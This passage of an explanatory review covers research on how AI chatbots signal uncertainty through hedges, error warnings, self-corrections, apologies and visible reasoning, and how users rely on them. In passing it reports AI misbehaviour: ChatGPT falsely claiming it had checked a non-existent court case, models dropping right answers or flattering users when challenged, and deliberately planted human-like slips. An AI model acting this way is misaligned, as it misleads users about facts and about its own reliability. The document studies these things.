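If a model writes "It was probably Oslo" and 5 of 20 new answers contradict this, its confidence in the sentence is 0.75. The model's average confidence across all its sentences with "probably" shows how much confidence the word stands for in that model. Liu and Cohan calculated such averages for 13 models on 11 sets of questions.

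The averages were fairly stable within one set of questions but less so between sets. When a hedge's average from one set was used to predict the model's confidence in new sentences, the typical error was 0.08 to 0.16 for sentences from the same set and 0.12 to 0.29 for sentences from a different set, depending on the model. For several models, the same hedge stood for more confidence on questions that were easier for the model. A user who had learned what "probably" meant in answers about history could therefore misread it in answers about medicine.

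Different hedges also reflected similar levels of confidence. Models seemed to rank them consistently largely because of the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation between rankings on different sets was 0.88 with unhedged sentences included and 0.27 without them. Users may therefore benefit from noticing a hedge, but they can learn much less from whether it is "possibly" or "probably". Yet people react strongly to such choices, as the gap between "pretty sure" and "pretty certain" showed.

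This measure captures consistency rather than truth, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time would count as fully confident. Even if its hedging matched that confidence perfectly, users would get no warning of the error.

### Marking the doubtful part

One long answer can contain both well-known facts and guesses, and a single hedge doesn't show which is which. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested more detailed ways of marking uncertainty. In the study, 192 people were given eight difficult medical questions, each with an AI answer, and half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty markings. Another saw a single percentage for the whole answer, a third saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer with a percentage for each argument, and a fourth saw uncertain words shaded in red. Everyone could follow links or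 search the web before deciding.

Shading individual words according to the model's word probabilities made people agree with the AI more often, on 73% of questions compared with 67% without any marking. Agreement rose from 52% to 57% when the AI was wrong and from 83% to 89% when it was right, so the shading seems to have made the answers more persuasive without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. Perhaps the unshaded words looked certain by comparison. Word probabilities also depend partly on how predictable the phrasing is, and a model can write a false claim in very predictable words.

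The diagram did not raise agreement, but people who saw it clicked fewer links and searched the web on 25% of questions, down from 34%. They were also less confident in their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram may have explained the uncertainty well enough for people to judge reliability without outside help. But their judgement did not improve. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, with no significant differences.

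The experiment can't isolate the effect of finer marking, because each version also used a different method of estimating uncertainty and a different display. The researchers also did not select answers for the quality of their uncertainty scores, and models are often overconfident when wrong. Better scores might have led to better decisions with the same displays.

### Questions as a sign of doubt

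A system can also reveal doubt by asking a question before it answers. In the puzzle game, "Which of the two pink pieces do you mean?" would have shown people where the problem was. But when Poelitz and colleagues replayed the instructions to three OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 asked such questions after only 3.5% of them, GPT-5 after 16.7% and GPT-5.5 after 6.2%. GPT-5 asked more often after instructions that had led to a wrong choice in the original game (22%) than after those that had led to a right one (11%). This difference almost disappeared when the researchers described the pieces in text instead of showing pictures.

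But people may not take a question as a sign of doubt. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked 180 people to get an assistant's help with everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or planning a trip. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Each person received three replies, two of which broke a requirement the person had been given. In one task, a smart lock had to be in place within a week. The assistant might ask whether the person wanted to install it themselves, then recommend an otherwise suitable lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

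People who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing the replies, compared with 81 seconds in the other group. They accepted 76% of the correct replies unchanged, compared with 61%, and 52% of the faulty ones, compared with 39%. Part of the increase was reasonable, because the questions allowed the assistant to match its replies to people's preferences, but the faulty replies still didn't meet the requirements.

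People accepted faulty replies most often when the mistake concerned something the assistant had asked about (60%, compared with 43% for other mistakes). Once the assistant had asked about installing the lock, people seem to have assumed that it had dealt with everything about installation. They felt better understood and more satisfied, but their trust ratings did not change.

Zheng and colleagues tested questions in which the assistant asked what people wanted, not questions about facts it was unsure of. A question such as "Are you certain that this is the right drug name?" might make people more careful. But designers can't count on users to see a question as an admission of doubt, because it may look like good service.

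### Hedges in everyday conversations

Participants in experiments know they are supposed to judge the answers, so they may notice hedges they would otherwise skim past. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) looked at 489,283 real exchanges with chatbots, of which 368,644 included a reply to a claim or recommendation that someone could check. They used a language model to sort these replies by whether the user accepted the answer and moved on, checked it ("Are you sure?") or challenged it by pointing out an error. Users checked or challenged the answer 28.7% of the time.

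Users scrutinized hedged answers, those with uncertain wording, only slightly more than other answers. The ratio of checking to accepting was 10% higher after hedged answers, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 4% higher, controlling for topic, answer length and model. In conversations about technical problems, users checked hedged answers a little more but challenged them less, perhaps because they have less reason to contradict an answer already expressed as uncertain.

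The hedges weren't assigned at random, so something else about the hedged answers may explain these differences. The transcripts also don't show whether the answers were right, and a user who checked an answer elsewhere would count as accepting it. Still, if hedges usually made people question an answer, a larger difference should have appeared across so many conversations. Overuse may be one reason it did not. In the exchanges with xAI's chatbot Grok, 62% of answers contained uncertain wording, which makes a hedge almost as easy to ignore as a notice that never varies.

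### When the user has nothing better to go on

Users who heed an AI's expression of doubt still have to find a better answer. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) showed people how confident an AI was in each recommendation. According to Poelitz and colleagues, people accepted more high-confidence recommendations than low-confidence ones, so they evidently noticed and broadly understood the scores. But their decisions did not improve, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI.

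In the 100-question example, hedged answers were right 30% of the time and the user alone was right 50% of the time, so the user did better by rejecting hedged answers. Rejecting them would have made no difference to the score of a user who would get only 30% right alone, and would have lowered the score of anyone less able. A hedge about a medicine is therefore most useful to someone who can ask a pharmacist. Searching the web may not be enough. One participant in the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues reported checking carefully online and felt very confident in the final answers, but got only half of them right, the same score as someone who had accepted everything the AI wrote.

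## Standing warnings that an AI can make mistakes

A standing warning is the same for every answer, unlike a hedge. OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* advises people to treat the chatbot's output as a first draft and adds, "Please check important information." BGR's *3 Uncomfortable Truths About Using Google Gemini* quotes the permanent footnote in Google's chatbot: "Gemini can make mistakes, so double-check it."

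The wording of ChatGPT's notice has changed several times. The screen shown to its first users, reproduced in *ChatGPT Disclaimers*, warned of incorrect or misleading information and added that the system was "not intended to give advice". A later version warned that it "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". The software developer Simon Willison called this a massive understatement, because ChatGPT also produced false support for its inventions, such as a statement that it had double-checked a non-existent court case in legal databases it could not access. By the time of *The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research*, the notice told users to "consider checking important information" and no longer included the sentence about advice. Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* still tells users not to rely on Gemini for medical, legal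 or financial advice, but it is a help page that users have to look for.

### What a constant notice can change

A short formula gives the value of any sign of fallibility:

odds of a wrong answer after the sign = odds before × (share of wrong answers with the sign / share of right answers with the sign)

In the first section's 100-question example, the fraction for diagnostic hedges is 0.7 / 0.075, or about 9.3, so a hedged answer has a 70% chance of being wrong, compared with 20% for all answers. A standing warning appears with every answer, so its fraction is 1 / 1 and the chance stays at 20%.

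The notice can still change how reliable a user thinks the system is overall, which may lead to better decisions about what to check. Checking is worthwhile when the chance of an error multiplied by the harm it would do is greater than the effort of checking. Suppose a check takes five minutes. A user who thinks the chatbot is wrong 1% of the time should check only if a mistake would be worse than losing 500 minutes. If a warning persuades the user that the true rate is 20%, the threshold falls to 25 minutes, and it makes sense to check train times as well as drug doses.

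Checking, unlike the notice, can separate right answers from wrong ones. A user who accepts all 100 answers scores 80. If the user checks 20 of them at random and every check succeeds, that corrects four mistakes on average and raises the score to 84. Rejecting more answers without checking them would lower the score, as it did in the first section.

Current notices do little to help users estimate how often a system is wrong, because they don't include an error rate. "Can make mistakes" is true of a system that is wrong once in a thousand answers and of one that is wrong half the time. A user who already believes the error rate is 1% has no reason to revise that estimate.

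### Logic problems and jars of beans

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a disclaimer against two more elaborate measures in a judge–advisor experiment, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the advisor. They recruited 400 Americans and analysed the answers of 397. Each participant attempted two logic problems from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographed jars. Half the advice on the logic problems was wrong, and the advice on the jars ranged from far too low to far too high.

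One group saw plain advice. A second saw the same advice followed by a disclaimer that began, "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". For a third, the researchers highlighted words the model had given a low probability. The fourth saw only an implicit answer, either an argument that pointed to one option without naming it or a calculation without its last step.

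The table gives overreliance as a share of bad advice and underreliance as a share of good advice. Both exclude cases where the first answer already agreed with the advice. For the jars, following the advice means moving more than halfway towards it.

| Version of the advice | Logic: overreliance | Logic: underreliance | Jars: overreliance | Jars: underreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56% | 34% | 61% | 20% |
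| Disclaimer | 44% | 29% | 53% | 26% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% | 58% | 20% |
| Implicit answer | 37% | 42% | 45% | 55% |

On the logic problems, highlighting and implicit answers significantly reduced overreliance, but people also seemed to reject more good advice. Only the disclaimer reduced both kinds of error. People with plain advice followed good advice 10 percentage points more often than bad, and the disclaimer widened that gap to 27 points. On the jars, the disclaimer barely changed the gap, which was 19 points without it and 21 with it. People moved less towards the advice, whether good or bad, as one would expect from a notice that never varies.

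Bo and colleagues suggest that the reminder improved judgement on the logic problems because it added just enough friction to interrupt a habit of agreeing. It may also have helped only on that task because people who took it seriously could reread the passage and test the argument, but could not count the hidden beans in a photograph.

The disclaimer's apparent benefit on the logic problems may also be due to chance. Neither of the two improvements was clearly significant alone. The ratio of good advice followed to bad advice followed did rise significantly, from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = .04). But the researchers made twelve comparisons of this ratio across the two tasks, counting three different definitions of following advice on the jars, and only this one was significant.

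Accuracy did not differ significantly between plain advice and any of the other versions. Across all four groups, participants got 36.0% of the logic problems right before the advice and 46.1% after it. They would have reached 62.1% if they had always chosen the right answer when either they or the model had it. Their average error on the jars was 45.7% before the advice and 47.0% after. Bo and colleagues count a switch from one wrong option to another as overreliance, which may partly explain why less overreliance did not improve scores, since such a switch does not change the score.

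Among people who followed the advice on the logic problems, only the group that saw the disclaimer gained less confidence from bad advice than from good advice. The disclaimer also took people little extra time, unlike the implicit answers.

### ChatGPT's notice in front of medical students

Bo and colleagues wrote their own disclaimer, which is longer and more demanding than the notices in real chatbots. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, used a real one, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." They gave 186 fourth-year medical students three short cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, the students read an argument for the other, which they believed came from ChatGPT, and could then change their diagnosis. Half of the students saw the warning, prominently displayed.

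Students changed their diagnosis in 15.3% of cases without the warning and 15.9% with it. The average weight of advice was 0.15, about half of what earlier judge–advisor research suggests. Kıyak and colleagues conclude that the students already gave ChatGPT's advice so little weight that a warning could hardly reduce it further.

This result doesn't firmly establish that the warning failed, because the margin of error includes true rates with the warning from about 8% to about 32%. The researchers also wrote the cases so that both diagnoses were plausible, so the trial can't show whether the students were right to keep their first choice. And because the students rarely followed ChatGPT's advice, a warning against overreliance had little room to change their behavior. The warning may have made some students think harder. Among those who kept their diagnosis, 60% of the warned group explained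 why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of the others (p = .059).

### Scepticism, checking and reliance

For a warning to work, the user must first suspect that an answer may be wrong, then check it, find the error and finally act on the result. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed the research with these steps in mind. The review focuses on chatbots that answer on behalf of a company, hospital or public body, which people usually use to get something done, not to test them. Few studies have examined such chatbots in real use, so most of the review's evidence comes from related situations, such as searching for a product or answering a quiz.

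All 18 studies in their table examined reliance, but only six examined checking and two examined scepticism. Researchers have mostly inferred scepticism and checking from reliance. If a warning leaves reliance unchanged, we often don't know whether people ignored it, meant to check and didn't, or checked and missed the error.

General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed. People relied less on wrong answers when they saw inconsistencies or cited sources, which make an answer easier to check. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, perhaps because an explained answer feels complete.

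In one of the studies they describe, by Spearing and colleagues (2025), a warning about AI as a source lowered people's general trust in AI. But the false claims that the AI had produced still influenced their reasoning about as much as before.

Much longer preparation may not be enough either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% of them did. The researchers planted serious errors in the suggestions for one group, and these physicians scored significantly lower for diagnostic reasoning than those with error-free suggestions. Because both groups had taken the course, the trial can't show how much it helped.

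### The decline of medical disclaimers

Some warnings are part of the answer, such as a chatbot's statement that it is not a doctor. These have become much rarer. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025 and counted the answers that contained such a statement.

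| Year of the models' release | Answers with a medical disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 (GPT-3.5 Turbo only) | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

They also asked models to interpret 1,500 medical images and report that the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their own results. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four models from 2025, still gave disclaimers for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. The other three almost never gave one, so a simple average over the four models would be about 10%. That is still a real decline from 2023, but a smaller one than reported.

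Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to consult a doctor, which may matter more to a patient than a statement that the model lacks qualifications. They also accessed the models through programming interfaces, so they would not have seen any notice that an app displays around the conversation.

It isn't obvious that users lost much as disclaimers became rarer. Disclaimers were never well matched to danger. GPT-3.5 Turbo attached them to 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions. With images, they were somewhat more common when the scan showed something serious, but a serious finding doesn't mean the model's answer is wrong. Models that interpreted images more accurately gave fewer disclaimers, so some of the decline may have accompanied a decline in errors. Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical answer,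 varied according to the seriousness of the case, but their study included no users, so it can't show whether that would change what patients do.

A warning can also be hard to find. The Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, a reprint of a Guardian investigation from February 2026, looked at the AI summaries above Google's search results. Google had said that these summaries tell people when to seek expert advice. For health questions, the warning appeared only after a click on "Show more", below the additional text and in smaller, lighter type.

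### High stakes and habit

The best argument for standing warnings is that they may prompt people to check when a mistake would be serious. Pat Pataranutaporn, a researcher at MIT, told the Guardian that disclaimers "disrupt this automatic trust" and make people engage more critically with medical information, according to MIT News. Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What’s going on?* similarly advises users to scrutinise "any high-stakes advice" from its Claude models. A warning can help in this way without identifying wrong answers, because users know better than the chatbot how much a mistake would matter to them.

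Some evidence suggests that warnings can have this kind of effect. Bo and colleagues cite earlier classroom research in which a disclaimer reduced students' reliance on incorrect guidance from a language model, and their own experiment with logic problems had a similar result. But none of these experiments compared high stakes with low ones, and Blanchard and colleagues found no study that varied the type of content to see whether people scrutinise riskier answers more. The medical students' cases were the closest to a high-stakes setting, and the warning made no detectable difference to the students' choices.

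A common argument is that people stop noticing a warning they see every day. Hospital staff call this alarm fatigue, because they learn to ignore monitors that sound too often for no good reason. People seem even more likely to ignore a chatbot's notice, since it also appears with every correct answer. Bo and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't test it. Their participants saw the disclaimer four times in about ten minutes, while a regular user of ChatGPT may have seen its notice thousands of times. The medical students may already have been used to that notice, which could also explain the lack of effect. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people for weeks and measure how often they check the AI's answers.

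If warnings lose their effect because people get used to them, rarer warnings should stay effective for longer. Bo and colleagues suggest showing disclaimers only where error rates are high, which would also make a disclaimer a sign that errors are more likely. In a study that Blanchard and colleagues describe, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) told people which kinds of case an AI system tended to get wrong. In three tasks, this helped people catch the system's errors and rely on it more appropriately. Developers have to know where a system fails before they can write such a warning, and have to rewrite it whenever a new model fails on different kinds of case.

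## Self-correction and apology

When a chatbot corrects an answer, it identifies a specific mistake, which a standing warning that it may be wrong can't do. Someone who reads "I gave you the wrong dose earlier, it should be 100 mg" knows what to stop believing, and can act on it if the message arrives before they take the tablet. They learn much less about the answers the chatbot hasn't corrected, which they will rely on next.

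### What ten corrections reveal

Suppose a system catches a share *c* of its errors and corrects them in front of the user, who has counted *k* corrections so far. On average, the system has made *k* / *c* errors, so

errors remaining = *k* / *c* − *k* = *k* × (1 − *c*) / *c*

The table applies this to a user who has received 100 answers and seen ten corrections.

| Share of errors caught | Errors made | Errors remaining | Share of the 90 uncorrected answers that are wrong |
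|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40 | 30 | 33% |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 11% |
| 90% | about 11 | about 1 | about 1% |

Users can see how many errors a system corrects, but not what share of its errors it catches. Ten corrections could come from a system that made 11 errors or from one that made 40. A system that corrects nothing may have made no errors, or it may have caught none of them. Outside feedback would help, but chatbot users seldom get any.

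A user can learn more by checking a few uncorrected answers than by counting corrections. In a random sample of 20 uncorrected answers, the user would find six or seven mistakes if the system caught 25% of its errors, and probably none if it caught 90%. A developer could also estimate *c*, the share of errors the system catches, by testing it on questions with known answers, though an estimate from history questions might not hold for medicine.

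The formula assumes that the system never "corrects" an answer that was already right. If two of the ten corrections did that, the system caught only eight real errors and created two new ones. With a catch rate of 90%, about three wrong answers would remain instead of one. This matters most when the correction follows a user's objection, because language models often abandon right answers under pressure.

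### Corrected typing errors

The best-known experiments on self-correction by chatbots used much smaller mistakes, typing errors. In *Imperfectly Human*, Bluvstein, Zhao and colleagues (2024) noticed that people in pratfall-effect studies usually acknowledged their blunders, as the quiz contestant did after spilling his coffee. In studies where spelling mistakes made writers look less able, nobody had corrected the mistakes. The researchers therefore suspected that what happens after an error matters more than the error itself, and they tested this in studies with 3,399 participants in total.

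In their second study, 518 people chatted with an agent that asked them ten personal questions. The agent was a simple program, but participants did not know whether it was a person or a machine. In one version it typed "helo" for "help" and "talking" for "taking", then sent the right word with an asterisk. On a seven-point scale of how human the agent seemed, participants rated the version that corrected its typos 4.07, the version without typos 3.45, and the version that left its typos uncorrected 3.50.

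Correcting the typos also made them more noticeable. When the agent left its typos alone, 38% of participants failed a question about which typo it had made, compared with 15% when it corrected them. Participants still thought the agent was more human when it corrected them.

In a third study, 386 participants watched an agent greet a customer. In one version, the agent typed "esle" for "else" and corrected it. Among participants who had been told that the agent was a chatbot, the correction raised its humanness score from 2.53 to 3.25. The score rose more, from 3.14 to 4.97, among those who did not know what the agent was, presumably because they took the typo as a clue.

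An agent that seems more human does not necessarily seem more capable. The known chatbot's warmth ratings hardly changed (4.68 with the corrected typo and 4.60 without), and its competence ratings did not change significantly. Averaged over chatbots, humans and unidentified agents, the corrected typo made the agent seem much more careless and error-prone (3.84 against 2.21), but people also expected it to be more helpful (4.59 against 4.10). Half of the helpfulness measure covered whether people expected the agent to understand them, so the gain may partly reflect how human it seemed. In the first live-chat study, the difference in expected helpfulness was not significant.

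Only one result comes close to measuring reliance. People who imagined contacting their phone company said they were more likely to look into a wi-fi offer if the agent recommending it had corrected a typo (3.88 against 3.41). They did not know whether the agent was a chatbot. Like the spilled coffee, the typo was peripheral to the agent's main task, and it had no bearing on whether the offer was any good. Bluvstein and colleagues acknowledge that correcting false information might have a different effect.

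### A chatbot that withdraws false health advice

*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) did test false information. The researchers recruited 120 people to chat for about 15 minutes with Drew, a sociable chatbot that asked about their day and told them Italian was its favourite cuisine. Drew then made a false claim about health, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, participants received a correction from Drew, from a web page or from "Dr. Kerry", a chatbot presented as an expert. They used seven-point scales to rate their belief in the false claim before and after the correction, and to rate Drew at the end.

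| Source of the correction | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise | Fall in belief in the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 | 2.79 |
| Web page | 4.76 | 4.78 | 2.61 |
| Dr. Kerry | 4.79 | 4.72 | 3.00 |

Drew's ratings were significantly higher after self-correction than after either of the other corrections. The falls in belief did not differ significantly. (The reported tests correspond to about 102 participants, not the full 120.)

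Sen and Lee conclude that only self-correction fixed the mistake without damaging Drew's credibility. This goes further than their design allows, because nobody rated Drew's trustworthiness before the error, and the study had no group in which Drew made no error or in which the error went uncorrected. Trust may have fallen in all three groups, but less steeply when Drew made the correction. The results therefore don't show whether self-correction restored trust, let alone raised it above its starting level. Sen and Lee themselves say that some people in the self-correction group did not fully regain their trust.

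Part of the difference may also come from what the other groups saw. Participants who saw Dr. Kerry could compare Drew with a more expert adviser. When Drew made the correction, it presented evidence and asked people to reconsider, so those participants had seen it argue well for something true.

Several participants took self-correction as a sign of honesty or improvement. One wrote that Drew "learns and updates his sources when he is wrong", but the researchers had planned both the error and the correction, so Drew had not learned anything. Real chatbots can likewise correct a mistake in one conversation and repeat it in the next. Another participant said that a little misinformation "makes the bot feel more real", which is consistent with the pratfall effect. When Drew did not correct itself, its friendliness could count against it. One participant who had heard from Dr. Kerry suspected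 Drew of being "super friendly to cover up" an intention to lie.

The most encouraging result for appropriate reliance is that belief in the false statements fell, by about the same amount whoever made the correction. The extra trust in Drew is less clearly good, because it would carry over to Drew's next claim whether or not that claim was true. The experiment did not test whether people would accept that next claim. Participants also rated a true statement on the same topic, which could show whether a correction makes people doubt true statements too, but the main analysis covers only the false ones.

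Rapport may make a correction more effective. Participants who reported disclosing more about themselves to Drew changed their belief more when Drew made the correction (r = .38), but not when the web page or Dr. Kerry did. Each group had only about 33 people, so this result needs to be replicated before it is used to design chatbots.

### What an apology adds

Chatbots often apologise as they correct themselves. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, asked 162 people to choose between apologies in conversations with a fictional user called Alice. The chatbot gave her the wrong time for a reservation, suggested nursing or teaching because she was a woman, or cited an article that did not exist. Alice noticed the mistake each time, and the chatbot apologised and offered a better answer. A rote apology was only "I'm sorry", an explanatory one gave the cause of the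 mistake, and an empathic one acknowledged the trouble it might have caused.

Participants preferred explanatory apologies overall, but empathic ones for the biased career advice. For the invented article, no preference was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Half of those who chose an explanatory apology said they appreciated the explanation, while 12% of those who rejected one complained of excuses or shifted blame. The rote apology appealed mainly because it was short.

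Participants also rated whether, after each kind of mistake, they would trust the chatbot to answer correctly next time, which Ashktorab and colleagues treat as willingness to use it again. Ratings were significantly higher after the wrong reservation time than after the biased advice or the invented article. This makes sense, because confusing time zones is a narrow fault, whereas an invented article casts doubt on every other reference. But these ratings compare errors rather than apologies, and the study had no group without an apology, so it doesn't show whether any of the three apologies works better than just giving the right answer.

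An explanation can help people rely on a chatbot appropriately if it tells them where else to expect mistakes. A traveller who learns that the chatbot overlooked a time zone should check the other times in the itinerary. The explanation for the invented article is even more useful, because the chatbot said that it generates responses "without real-time verification". That gave Alice good reason to look up the second article it offered, but she replied that it sounded right. The researchers wrote her reply, so it isn't evidence of what real users do. An explanation also has to be true, and a language model can give a plausible but false one as easily as it made the original mistake.

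### Repairing trust after repeated failures

Robotics researchers study apologies as a form of trust repair, which *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) defines as planned action to rebuild damaged trust. The other common strategies are explanations, denials and promises, and the evidence for all of them is mixed. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) cites experiments by Esterwood and Robert in which none of the four fully restored a robot's trustworthiness after three failures. *When Robots Say No* (2025) suggests that trust may not have had time to recover between the failures. Trust also drops more sharply when a robot breaks a promise than after simpler attempts at repair, according to research described in *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026).

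*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) measured trust at the outset, which Sen and Lee's experiment did not, and then after a success, after a scripted failure and after an apology. The apology restored part of the lost trust, but it improved people's view of the robot's communication more than their view of its competence. Participants aged 18 to 24 soon lost the trust they had regained.

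When trust recovers only partly after an apology, that may be the right response, though researchers often treat it as a shortcoming. In the earlier example of an adviser who was either an expert or a guesser, one wrong answer divided the odds of expertise by ten. An apology doesn't change those odds if experts and guessers are equally likely to apologise. Trust should recover when the adviser starts giving right answers or when there is evidence that someone has fixed the fault. Sen and Lee describe robot research consistent with this, in which demonstrating an actual improvement raised trust above its initial level.

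Words can still change what people do. *When Robots Say No* describes a simulated emergency in which the timing of a robot's attempt to repair trust affected how many people followed it out of the building, although that timing has no bearing on whether the robot can find the way out.

### Giving way when challenged

Many of the corrections that chatbot users see come only after they object to an answer. In the FlipFlop experiment, described in *Not One Belief* (2026), the question "Are you sure?" was enough to make language models change their answers, and their accuracy fell. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), the same kinds of pressure made the two models switch from a right answer to a wrong one 41.8% and 43.1% of the time, but from a wrong answer to the right one only 12.5% and 14.0% of the time.

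If the first of these models answered 80 of 100 questions correctly and a user challenged every answer, then at those rates it would abandon about 33 right answers and fix two or three wrong ones, leaving about 49 right. Challenging every answer would raise the score only if fewer than about a quarter of the first answers were right. Both models are small, and larger ones may abandon fewer right answers when challenged.

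When a model gives way, however, the change of answer is some evidence that it was unsure to begin with. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found that a mildly worded opposing opinion had about 40 percentage points more effect on questions where the model was near its own borderline than on those where it was certain. But in the most affected models, about half of the total effect came from questions on which they had been certain. A user who gets a model to change its answer should probably treat both answers as doubtful and check another source, rather than assume the second is correct.

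Some users become suspicious when a chatbot is inconsistent. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), one participant thought a chatbot was unreliable "because it changed its opinion to mine when I questioned it once". *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that people relied less on a language model's inconsistent responses than on its consistent ones, even though they were unlikely to know the answers themselves.

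A chatbot's tone seems to affect whether users become suspicious when it comes round to their view. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people discuss driverless cars with a chatbot that began with a balanced view. It then either stayed balanced or adopted the participant's opinion, in a neutral or a complimentary tone. Participants found the complimentary chatbot less authentic when it adopted their opinion than when it stayed balanced (3.55 against 4.03 on a seven-point scale), but found the neutral one more authentic when it did so (4.09 against 3.71). They also tended to put more trust in a chatbot they found more authentic. The topic was a matter of opinion, so nobody received a wrong answer. If the pattern also holds for facts, users may be quick to doubt a chatbot that flatters them as it backs down, and more easily misled by one that replaces a right answer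 with a wrong one in a neutral tone.

### Visible revision in reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and some products show these steps or a summary of them. The steps often include apparent self-corrections, where the model breaks off and tries again. A user might assume that each one is a caught error.

*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) examined three mid-sized models and found that their backtracking often corrected no error. The models proposed an answer about eight times per run on average, but about 87% of runs contained only one distinct answer. Their visible hesitation was therefore a poor guide to how much their answers had changed. Adjusting an internal signal of confidence shortened the reasoning and left accuracy about the same.

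Genuine reversals are more informative, but far from reliable. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied a model that reasons internally without writing out its steps, so users would not see it change its answer. The model switched from one settled answer to another on 32% of questions. Its accuracy was 34% higher on these questions than on the rest, but only 52% of the switches ended at the right answer.

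Few studies have examined how people respond to visible revisions. In a small study, *ReTrace* (2025), some participants reported more doubt after seeing repeated self-checks and hesitations, while most others said following the reasoning made them more confident. The questions were easy, and participants got about nine in ten right whichever display they used, so neither reaction could have affected their judgement much.

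People may also miss a revision. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people reasoning in six formats and asked where it shifted to a different interpretation or approach. Even in the best format for this task, only 64% of responses identified a shift. The formats that participants liked best did not help them most. With the most popular format, which set out a plan first, they reported an error in 19.2% of correct examples, compared with 7.7% for plain step-by-step reasoning. None of the six formats had the model repeatedly criticise and revise its own work, so their value for self-correction remains untested.

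Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether reading a model's reasoning helps people decide which of its answers to accept. They gave high-school graduates eight difficult science and mathematics problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Each group had 25 people.

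| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning persuades people to accept answers whether or not they are right, but in their data, people who saw the full reasoning accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones. They judged 60.4% of answers correctly, compared with 53.8% for people who saw only the answers. People who saw arguments for and against each answer also judged 60.4% correctly, but accepted fewer right and wrong answers than those who saw the full reasoning. If that difference holds up in larger groups, showing arguments for and against would be safer where accepting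 a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

When participants said the reasoning had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they said it had not helped, they accepted only 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Perhaps muddled reasoning is a sign of a wrong answer, and these participants were right to be put off by it. The experiment did not separate second thoughts from the rest of the reasoning, so it's unclear whether they helped put participants off.

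## Whether developers gain by making AI likeably imperfect

Bluvstein and colleagues planted typing errors in a chat agent's messages, and people thought the agent more human when it corrected them. A company could plant such slips too, or have its voice assistant say "um", if it expected customers to like the product better for them. The business case for doing so rests on four claims:

1. Small imperfections make a system better liked.
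2. A system that people like gets more use, keeps its users longer or earns more money.
3. The imperfection costs less in perceived competence than it gains in liking.
4. Developers know this and act on it.

"Imperfection" can mean three things here. An added flaw is a human-like lapse that a developer includes on purpose, such as a hesitation, a typing error or a delay. A candid admission tells the user about a real limit of the system, as in "I couldn't find that order". A real error left unfixed is a wrong answer that the developer has failed to prevent or has not tried to prevent. Real errors and candid admissions help users judge how far to rely on the system. An added flaw such as an "um" may be charming, but it need not be related to whether the system's answers are correct.

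### The "um" in Google Duplex

In May 2018 Google announced Duplex, a system that phoned hair salons and restaurants to make bookings. Quartz quoted a sample call in which Duplex said, "Umm, I'm looking for something around May 3rd", and asked for a time "between 10am and, uh, 12pm".

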